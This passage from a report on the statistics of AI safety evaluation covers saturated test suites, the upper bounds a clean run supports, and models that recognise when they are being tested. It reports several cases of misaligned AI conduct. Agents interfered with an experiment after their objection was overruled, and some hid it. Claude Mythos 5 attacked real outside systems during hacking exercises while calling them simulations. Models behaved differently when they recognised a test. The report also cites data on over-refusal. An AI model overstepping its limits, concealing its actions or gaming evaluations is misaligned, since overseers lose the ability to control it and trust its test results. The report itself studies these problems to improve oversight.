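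The original failures also show that developers can focus their efforts on the uses they have in mind. Nearly all of Anthropic's training of Claude 4 against harmful behaviour consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. This had been enough while people mostly chatted with models. Kutasov and colleagues think the lack of training with tools largely explains why Claude 4 misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Just adding tools to the old training conversations substantially reduced the problem, even when the tools were of no use for the request.

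A year after the blackmail study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures in new situations. In one, an agent is working on an AI company's experiment, and the project leader has overruled its objection to the experiment. Five Claude models each interfered with the experiment without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs. They always told the team what they had done, so this was much milder than blackmail. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11.

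These figures show that models with a perfect score on the old test still had related problems that a new test could find. They don't estimate failure rates in real use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce failures and adjusted this one mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Secret, refreshed and single-use tests

Recht and colleagues describe an ideal arrangement that they could not find for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Someone would collect all the tests at once, split them at random and lock one part away for years. Both parts would be equally difficult at the start, so any later gap in scores beyond chance would be due to overfitting. The drawback is that each part is smaller than the full suite. If a developer locks away 500 of its 1,000 prompts and eventually runs them once, the best upper bound it can get on the failure rate from them is 0.6%.

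Test prompts are also hard to keep secret. An outside tester who reaches a model through its developer's servers has to send the developer every prompt. Singh and colleagues point out that companies that serve their own models on the Arena can collect all the prompts those models receive. Restricted benchmarks can also leak indirectly, for instance when a developer trains one model on the output of another. Keeping the prompts secret also prevents outsiders from checking that they are sensible.

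A third party could run a secret suite and report only whether the model passed. This would preserve most of the suite's value as evidence, but the developer might then release a model with a dangerous fault that the tester had already found. Fixing the fault matters more than protecting the test. After the fix, the tester can rerun the old prompts to confirm that the known failure is gone, as SecureBio did when it retested GPT-6.2 Astra, and try new prompts of the same kind to see whether the fix works on those too.

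*AIR-BENCH Live* automates most of the work of writing those new prompts, and its latest run added 21 categories of risk, drawn from new laws and policies. But when the difficulty of the prompts changes between editions, a reader can't tell whether a lower score means a worse model. Prompts written by a model may also miss the kinds of failure that the model would not predict.

The strictest remedy is to use each test only once. For 20 versions of a model and 1,000 tests each, that takes 20,000 prompts, and repeated attempts still raise the chance that some version passes by luck. If every version fails 0.3% of the time, the chance that at least one passes its own fresh set is again 64%. Developers can use fewer prompts by reusing old ones freely during development and saving one fresh set for the final candidate. If that candidate fails, the developer needs another fresh set and has to count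 the extra attempt.

Disclosing the number of attempts takes almost no effort. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score, forbid companies from withdrawing bad ones, and limit how many private variants each company can test at once, perhaps to three. A system card could also state how many versions of the model were run through the suite, how the earlier versions did, and whether the developer saw the prompts they failed, so that readers know which upper bound applies.

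## What is lost when every model scores near the top

Overfitting makes a score misleading, but even an accurate score can be nearly useless when a test is saturated, meaning that nearly every model scores at or near the maximum. If one model fails in 1 conversation out of 10,000 and another in 1 out of 100,000, both will usually score 100% on 1,000 random tests. Both scores are close to the true pass rates, but they don't show that the first model fails ten times as often.

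### How much one test can reveal

People who design exams have a standard way to calculate this loss. In the Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory, each test taker has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

For a safety suite, θ is how safe the model is and P is its chance of passing a given test. A test is informative if a small change in θ moves P a lot compared with the random variation in the result. The slope of P is P(1 − P), and so is the variance of a single pass or fail. Information is the slope squared, divided by the variance:

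$$I = \frac{[P(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = P(1-P)$$

This is largest when the model passes half the time, and it falls to zero as P approaches 1.

| Chance of passing | Information per test | Tests needed to equal 100 tests at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 280 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 250,000 |

If a model passes 1,000 random tests without a failure, the rule of three still puts its failure rate below about 0.3%. But θ measures ratios between failure rates. A tenfold difference between two low rates is about 2.3 units, however low the rates are, and the tests provide almost no information about such differences when both rates are below 0.3%.

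With 1,000 random tests each, the two models above have about a 90% chance of tying, a 9% chance of being ranked correctly, and a 1% chance of being ranked wrongly. With 100,000 tests each, the worse model would fail about ten times and the better one about once, which is usually enough to rank them.

A suite of harder prompts can be much smaller. If the worse model fails half of them, the better one would fail about 9% under the Rasch model, and 20 prompts would almost always rank the two correctly. But the Rasch model assumes a single scale of safety, so that a model that does better on hard prompts also does better on ordinary ones. Results on OpenAI's hard prompts often mispredicted the direction of changes in real use, so a harder suite may separate two models and still rank them wrongly.

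Saturation hides trends in the same way. If the failure rate starts at 1 in 100,000 and doubles with each new version, it is 16 times as high by the fifth. If each version is given 1,000 random tests, there is still a 73% chance that all five pass every test, and a plot of their scores would then be a flat line at 100%.

### Developers who retire their own safety tests

OpenAI has said that some of its safety tests have reached this point. The *ChatGPT agent* system card introduced a harder set of conversations because recent models were close to perfect on the standard test of forbidden content. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated that the older test "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes" and said the company would soon stop publishing it.

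A reader of the same card could easily miss a large difference between two scores near 100%. On jailbreak prompts about violence, GPT-5's reasoning model gave a safe reply 99.9% of the time and its predecessor, o3, 99.2%. OpenAI described the two models as generally on par across its jailbreak tests, but on these prompts o3 failed eight times as often. The published table doesn't give the number of prompts, so it's hard to judge whether the difference is due to chance. With 1,000 prompts, o3 would have failed eight times and GPT-5 once, and two equally safe models would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

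Replacement tests can also saturate quickly. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them, and instead used automated attacks introduced with GPT-5.6. Astra resisted 99.99% of the attacks in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and OpenAI already calls that test saturated. On attacks hidden in web pages and other outside content, the score rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, an 18-fold cut in failures. Another 18-fold cut would raise the score by only 0.2 percentage points.

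Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also includes new, harder safeguard tests. A harder suite gives more information about the current model, but its scores can't be compared with earlier models' scores unless the developer runs those models on the new suite too. OpenAI does this for some older models, and warns readers not to compare scores across system cards because its policies, graders and data change.

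Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills. They compared the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ with the statistical uncertainty in that gap, SE:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right]$$

The index is close to 1 when the top models are indistinguishable. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. The four benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated than the public ones, though four is too few to show whether secrecy helps. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a smaller standard error. If all five models score 100%, the estimated standard error is zero, and the formula would break down without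 the small constant added to it.

Studies of saturation in safety tests are scarcer. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares fixed safety tests with newly generated prompts. Across models, scores on one fixed test, WildGuard, correlated at 0.68 with scores on the new prompts. For another, LlamaGuard-1, the correlation was −0.06, so its scores did not predict which models would do better on the new prompts. This could be due to saturation, or to the test measuring something different.

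### Safer models or easier tests

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is not bad in itself. If a benchmark is valid, it may mean that models have mastered the task. A full score on a safety suite may likewise mean that models have become safer. Or the tests may be too easy, or too familiar because the prompts have leaked into training data. (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that leaks of this kind grew sharply worse within a month.) The score is the same in each case, but further tests should give different results:

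| What the developer runs | If models are safer | If the tests are too easy | If the tests are too familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompts on older models known to misbehave | Old models fail | Old models pass | Old models fail |
| New prompts of the same kind and difficulty | New model passes | New model passes | New model fails some |
| Harder prompts of the same kind | New model beats old ones | New model may do no better | New model may do no better |

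OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for Astra comes close to allowing the comparisons in the upper two rows. Earlier models refused these prompts less often, so the prompts were not easy for them. To check whether Astra was refusing only familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used to make training data. Astra refused at high rates, which is decent evidence that it is harder to jailbreak than earlier models. The evidence would be weaker if the held-out attacker relied on much the same tricks as the attackers used for training.

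A model can also reach a high score by refusing too much. In *SSP-Bench*, models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% on safety but complied with only 78% to 84% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Across all the models, safety scores and unnecessary refusals rose together (correlation 0.84). A model that refuses too much may be safe in the narrow sense that the suite measures. But users will complain about the refusals, and if the developer then trains the model to refuse less, the developer can no longer rely on the old score.

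### A coding test that wore out below 100%

Scores on a test suite can level off well before any model gets a perfect score. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks mentioned earlier, the best result rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

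OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the best models were already near the top of the usable range.

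GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

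A perfect score on SWE-benchVerified would be a reason for suspicion, and the same can be true of a safety test. If the grader wrongly marks 2% of good replies as failures, a model that behaves ideally will score 98%, and one that scores 100% has probably learned the grader's mistakes. This could happen wherever the grading rules are strict, as when Anthropic counted many replies that discouraged drug use as failures. But SWE-bench Verified doesn't show how quickly safety suites stop being informative. Its problems and solutions were public from the start, and a leaked solution helps a model in a way that a leaked jailbreak may not.

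### Asking for the right answer every time

Developers can sometimes learn more from an easy suite by scoring it more strictly. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. To exclude saturated tasks, the researchers started each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

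On single tries, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently right answers across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, the five models' scores fell to an average of 86%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

Much of the fall comes from requiring four passes instead of one, since a model that passes each independent try 97% of the time will pass four in a row only 89% of the time. Part of the wider spread between models is also sampling error, because an average over 136 families is noisier than one over 544 prompts. By a rough calculation, the range among the top five grew about sixfold and the sampling error about fourfold, so the stricter score separates the models better, but by much less than the wider range suggests.

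The exam measures elementary skills, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the 86% isn't evidence of how often a model will help with a crime. The exam's scoring rule does suit some safety tests. When an attacker can keep trying, as with the repeated runs discussed earlier, the developer needs to know whether the model resists every attempt. OpenAI scores its tests against adaptive attackers this way, counting Astra as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts allowed. But stricter scoring can't add information to a perfect pass rate, because a model that never failed also has a perfect strict score. To learn more, the developer has to run more attempts or find harder prompts.

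### When a low score is the reassuring one

Developers also test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. A low score on these tests is reassuring because a model that can't carry out an attack won't do so for anybody. Developers lose that reassurance when models score near the top. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, notes that the model solved about 100% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, given 30 tries at each. The post quotes Anthropic's conclusion that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression".

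When a model gets a full score on a refusal suite, the result looks like good news, so readers have little reason to ask whether the suite was too easy. Misreading a full score on a hacking suite is less likely to lead to an unsafe release, because a cautious developer will assume the model is dangerous until better tests show otherwise.

The same problem occurs at low scores, because P(1 − P) also goes to zero as P approaches 0. If every model scores 0% on a very hard hacking exercise, the developer can't tell whether the next model will be close to succeeding or far from it.

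The safety policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling a dangerous capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and OpenAI responded by strengthening its protections. Once a model can do the harm, its developer has to justify releasing it on the basis of refusals, filters and monitoring. When capability tests can no longer rule out a danger, developers therefore rely more on refusal tests, where saturation is easy to miss because a high score is reassuring.

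### What an old suite is still good for

A saturated suite is still worth keeping because it can reveal a large regression, even if it is too easy to show further improvement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, argues that a saturated benchmark can still work as a coarse filter even when it can't reliably rank the best models. If the last version of a model failed one prompt on a 1,000-prompt suite and the next version has a failure rate of 1% on the same suite, the new version will fail about ten prompts, with less than a 1% chance of failing two or fewer.

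In Anthropic's standard safety tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although in longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A developer that had retired its standard tests because earlier models did well on them could have missed the decline.

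Old safety prompts are well suited to this kind of regression testing. A prompt that once exposed a real failure is still worth running even if every model has passed it for two years, because retraining can bring the failure back and another run takes little compute. The prompts don't need to be difficult or secret, as long as the developer doesn't train on them. If a developer stops publishing the results, as OpenAI planned to do with its standard test, it can still run the suite itself, but outsiders can no longer notice when an old fault returns.

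## When the model can tell that it is being tested

A secret, representative and difficult suite can still give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than it would in use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for three separate things: the model can detect a test, it says that it is being tested (usually in the written reasoning it produces before answering), or it acts differently because of the test.

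A model can recognise a test and still answer exactly as it would have otherwise, and it can also behave better under test without ever mentioning the test. Recognising the test makes a perfect pass rate misleading only if it changes the model's behaviour. Researchers know more about whether models recognise tests than about whether they behave differently as a result, because recognition is much easier to measure.

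### A thousand tests that count as ten

Suppose an unsafe model behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test, and it detects 99% of tests. It would pass 990 of the developer's 1,000 tests however badly it behaves in use. Only the other ten are evidence about its behavior there, and passing all ten gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on its failure rate, compared with 0.3% when all 1,000 tests count. The upper bound on daily failures rises from 30,000 to 2.6 million.

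A real model may behave only somewhat better when it detects a test. Let d be the share of tests it detects, and let r be its failure rate in those tests divided by its failure rate p in use. A random test then records a failure with probability p(1 − d + dr), so n tests are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,(1-d+dr)$$

tests that the model can't recognise. For 1,000 clean tests:

| Tests detected | Failure rate in detected tests | Effective tests | 95% upper bound |
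|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | zero | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | zero | 10 | 26% |
| 99.9% | zero | 1 | 95% |
| 99% | a tenth of the rate in use | 109 | 2.7% |
| 99% | half the rate in use | 505 | 0.6% |
| 99% | same as in use | 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a model detects nearly every test and fails half as often in those tests as it otherwise would, the developer loses about half of the evidence. The loss is severe only if detection almost eliminates the failures.

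The 26% figure assumes that the model fails to recognize exactly ten of the tests. If each test instead has an independent 1% chance of going unrecognized, the bound is 30%, the same as for a grader that catches only 1% of failures. Adding known failures to the batch would reveal a bad grader but not this problem, because here the grader works and the model doesn't fail on the tests it recognizes.

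The calculation also assumes that the ten undetected tests are a fair sample of real use, but they are more likely to be the most ordinary-looking tests. If the model fails mainly on dangerous requests and detects every test that contains one, the ten tests provide no evidence about those failures. A third assumption is that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If it sometimes does, it behaves well in those cases too, and the bound is too pessimistic.

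### How recognisable tests are

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts of the model's work to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also used a monitor to look for places where the original model's reasoning said that it was being evaluated, and another to look for "metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody oversees or checks its work. Williams and colleagues obtained these results:

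| Transcripts | Called a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Two private OpenAI tests scored 98.9% and 99.5% in the first column.

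That column shows how recognisable the tests are to a reader who has the whole transcript and has been told to look. It doesn't show what the model noticed while it was working. The fresh copy relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was usually trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

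A model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. All of the tests for cheating were recognisable, but the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. The model reasoned about oversight in three quarters of the runs, yet a tester who searched only for explicit mentions would have concluded that awareness was rare.

None of the three measures shows how often GPT-5.2 would have misbehaved if it had mistaken the tests for real use. Williams and colleagues report that this kind of reasoning seemed to influence the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations, but this is a judgement about what the model wrote. A direct comparison of its behaviour would be stronger evidence.

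OpenAI's collection also contained no suite of plain harmful requests, the kind that system cards usually report. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) included one, StrongREJECT, among the 13 benchmarks in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to judge whether each came from a test. The wording of the question strongly affects such judgments, so they assembled 20 questions, four from an earlier study and 16 of their own. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best combination of up to five questions.

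Each judge's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 judges' scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Tests made of harmful requests were also recognizable. Even with the question that worked worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified transcripts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of such requests, as tests 90% of the time.

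These models were worse at recognising real use. In one experiment, six models classified transcripts of real coding sessions and mistook them for tests about half the time. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would therefore behave well in much of its real coding work, and would fail less often in use than the calculation above assumes.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the ability to detect tests. They also had to assume that the judges' answers reflected their actual ability, since a model could hide its ability by giving wrong answers.

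### How much behaviour moves

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured both test detection and behaviour in 37 open models. These models had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. They were much smaller than the leading commercial models and worse at detecting tests. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people on the same kind of transcripts.

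Much of this ability came from recognizing the format of the prompts. When the researchers used a set in which some real requests were written like exam questions and some tests were written casually, the best score fell to 0.62. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.68 to 0.51, which is close to chance.

To measure behaviour, Nayan and colleagues gave 35 of the models 200 harmful requests in several versions. The requests stayed the same, but some versions added a sentence about the situation:

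| What the prompt added | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the reply | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

If we take the first two rows at face value, a model that knows it is being graded fails about 73% as often. A thousand recognised tests would then give as much evidence as about 730 unrecognised ones, and the bound would rise from 0.3% to 0.41%, which is far below 26%.

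Even that modest correction is doubtful because, as the third row shows, telling the models that the situation was real reduced compliance slightly more than telling them about a grader. Both sentences may have worked as a general reminder to be careful. The unaltered requests also came from a public benchmark, so the responses to them don't show how the models behave when they don't suspect a test.

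Averages can hide large effects on particular models. One of these two kinds of framing lowered one model's compliance by 44 percentage points. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points for Qwen2 7B but hardly changed the average. When a language model did the grading, 21 of 140 comparisons between a reworded version and the original were statistically significant, but only one was when a program searched for keywords.

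Nayan and colleagues found that the models best at classifying transcripts as tests or real use were the least affected by the framing of harmful requests (a correlation of −0.79), and model size did not explain this. A simple version of the worry predicts the opposite, that models better at detecting tests will change their behaviour more. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers also altered the internal activity associated with the difference between tests and real use. The model complied with more harmful requests when they pushed this activity towards "test" and with fewer when they pushed it towards "real use". Random changes had no such effect.

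These results come from small models and short requests, so they are weak evidence about how a far more capable agent behaves over a long task. They do show that a detection score can't be used in place of r.

### When a model treats real people as part of the exercise

A model has a reason to behave well if it suspects that somebody is checking its conduct, but it has one less reason if it suspects that its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt. In several incidents in 2026, a model wrongly suspected that its surroundings were simulated.

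Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but an error in the set-up left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all security companies' scanners. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into a real company's database.

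During the incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described what was happening as a simulation. Anthropic showed the replies the model had received from outside systems to fresh copies of the same model, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. Mythos 5 had clearly read them that way in about 1% of cases during the incident. The model could recognise the evidence, but explained it away during the task.

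Anthropic then reran the model from points in the incident with edited evidence. When the model was about to commit to the malicious package, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of runs, which rose to 88% with stronger signs that the situation was real. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs in both cases. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of runs.

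The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July 2026, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

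Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run with simulated replies from the internet. Long-running agents periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

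Placement may explain why Anthropic's clear statement changed the model's behaviour and the institute's clarifications did not. When Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The institute's clarifications were inside a long summary of a plan already under way.

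Mythos 5 therefore seems to have talked about a simulation partly as an excuse to finish the task, since changing what it said about reality did little to change what it did. Newer models might behave better when they believe the targets are real. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and did so in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

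If a model fails more often when it detects that a test scenario isn't real, r is above 1 and a clean result is stronger evidence than it appears. If the model detected 99% of tests and failed twice as often in those, 1,000 clean tests would count as 1,990 undetected ones, and the bound would fall to 0.15%. A developer can't use this lower bound without evidence that the effect applies to the model and the failure in question.

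A developer also should not dismiss a failure because the model said it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such failures as important evidence, since models have also said this while attacking real people. They also cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use, although the work was real.

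### Two zeros with different explanations

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a chance to attack someone outside the exercise. They counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to that outsider, and read the models' reasoning in the other runs to see why they hadn't tried.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
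|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, had a perfect score. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might carry out the attack. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether Opus 5.5 did better than Mythos 5 because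 it is better aligned or because it is better at recognizing tests.

Opus 5.5 had 300 clean runs. If we generously treat them as independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in situations like these. But if the model recognised 99% of the runs as tests and behaved well for that reason alone, only three runs count and the bound rises to 63%.

Astra's 32% is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89% of its runs, its output correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might attack less often in a real exercise with access to the real internet.

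### What more realistic tests can do

The most direct remedy is to use tests that the model can't distinguish from real use. OpenAI's replayed conversations come close, because GPT-5.2 took them for tests no more often than it did real conversations. Even if it behaved perfectly in every replay it took for a test, 1,000 replays would still provide as much evidence as about 949 tests it didn't recognise, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise only from 0.30% to 0.32%.

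However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment. Before a release, the new model must continue conversations that an older model began. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages and found that the judges' scores still depended on which model had written the original conversation. A new model might therefore detect that earlier replies are not its own, although nobody has shown that this would change its behaviour.

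Similar rates of suspicion are also weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI asked the detector whether a conversation was a test, not whether it was a replay. A detector could label 5% of real conversations and 5% of replays as tests and still be able to tell the two apart when shown one of each. OpenAI ran that stricter comparison on its simulated coding tasks, and a model based on GPT-5.4 performed close to chance, though a later model may notice more.

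The most serious failures are the hardest to test realistically. Ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to sabotage its developer or attack a stranger, so testers have to invent such situations, and GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly all of the scheming tests they invented. A hacking exercise looks most real when it is connected to the internet, which is how the institute's test came to affect real people. The institute no longer connects its tests by default. Isolating the model protects outsiders but makes the test look less real.

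When testers can't hide a test, they can try to measure how recognizing it changes the model's behavior. Nayan and colleagues recommend running each prompt in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use, along with harmless prompts to check for differences caused by the test equipment. The ratio of the two failure rates is an estimate of r. But a perfect pass in both versions leaves no failures to compare, so the developer would again have to rely on older models and assume that the new one responds to recognition as they did.

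Testers can also report how easily models could recognise their scenarios as tests. The institute has used questions like those in EvalDetectBench to measure this in its own alignment tests. In one such test, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four leading models act as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Readers need to know how realistic the models found the set-up to judge how much weight to give such a result.

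Even a test that no model could distinguish from today's use can't rule out a failure that depends on a condition that hasn't occurred yet. A model might misbehave only after a certain date, or only when it has access to a system that doesn't exist yet. It would pass every realistic test before release, even if it couldn't tell that it was being tested.

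## Combining a clean result with other evidence

A developer that releases a model after 1,000 clean tests also knows how its earlier models behaved, roughly what the new one can do, and which filters will run alongside it. Any confidence that the failure rate is far below 0.3% has to come mostly from this other knowledge, and an assessor can work out how much of it does.

### What an observer has to believe beforehand

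Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that must have a median time to failure of a million hours, meaning an even chance of running that long without failing. In testing, it has run for 1,000 hours without a failure. An observer who began with no opinion would give it about a 0.1% chance of running another million hours without failing.

To see what it would take to reach 50%, Littlewood and Strigini describe the observer's prior with a gamma distribution, a family of curves set by two numbers, α and β. After a clean test of length t₀, the chance of surviving a further time t is

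$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t)=\left(\frac{\beta+t_0}{\beta+t_0+t}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Setting t₀ to zero gives the chance before the test that the program will last a million hours. One prior that yields a 50% chance after the test, with α = 0.11 and β = 837.2, already gave a 45.8% chance before it. Another, with α = 0.5, gave 49.9%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who believes, after so short a test, that the program will last a million hours must have believed it at the start.

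That is a little too strong. With β = 1 and α = 0.1003, the observer starts at 25% and still ends at 50%. This observer expected the program to be either very good or very bad, and gave it only an even chance of getting through the first 1,000 hours, so the clean run came as news. Bayes' rule puts a general limit on how much a pass can add to any claim:

$$P(\text{claim}\mid\text{pass})\le\frac{P(\text{claim})}{P(\text{pass})}$$

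The observer who started at 45.8% thought a clean run was about 92% likely, so seeing one could multiply the probability of any claim by at most 1.09. A developer that has spent weeks fixing a model until it passes is usually even more confident that the final run will be clean, and so learns even less from it.

### The worst prior that fits

Few assessors can defend a full prior distribution for the failure rate. They might be able to defend a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in a million", but not a particular distribution. If they pick one for convenience, they add assumptions they can't justify, and when the tests contain no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on those assumptions.

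Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. The assessor states only the part of the prior that they can defend. Of all the priors that fit this partial statement, the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the tests. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to tests with a few failures. The case with no failures is simple enough to derive here.

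Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the failure rate is at most ε. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most b, which is larger than ε. The chance of a clean run, (1 − x)^n for a failure rate of x, falls as x rises. The worst prior therefore looks like this:

1. The share θ sits exactly at ε. Of all the rates that the assessor called low, this one makes a clean run least likely, so the tests do the least to support it.
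2. The share 1 − θ sits just above b. Anywhere between ε and b it would count in favour of the claim. Far above b, the clean run would discredit it.

Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{rate}\le b\mid\text{pass})\ \ge\ \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

Suppose the developer in the running example is 90% confident that the model fails at most once in a million conversations (10 times a day), and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000 (1,000 times a day). After 1,000 clean tests, the developer's confidence in the weaker claim rises from 90% to 90.9%.

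| Confidence before testing | After 1,000 clean tests | After 10,000 | Clean tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 23% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 29,700 |
| 90% | 90.9% | 96% | 7,500 |

The middle row requires almost exactly the number of tests given by the rule of three, which is 30,000. Compared with that figure, an assessor who starts at 90% confidence needs a quarter as many tests, and one who starts at 10% needs many more.

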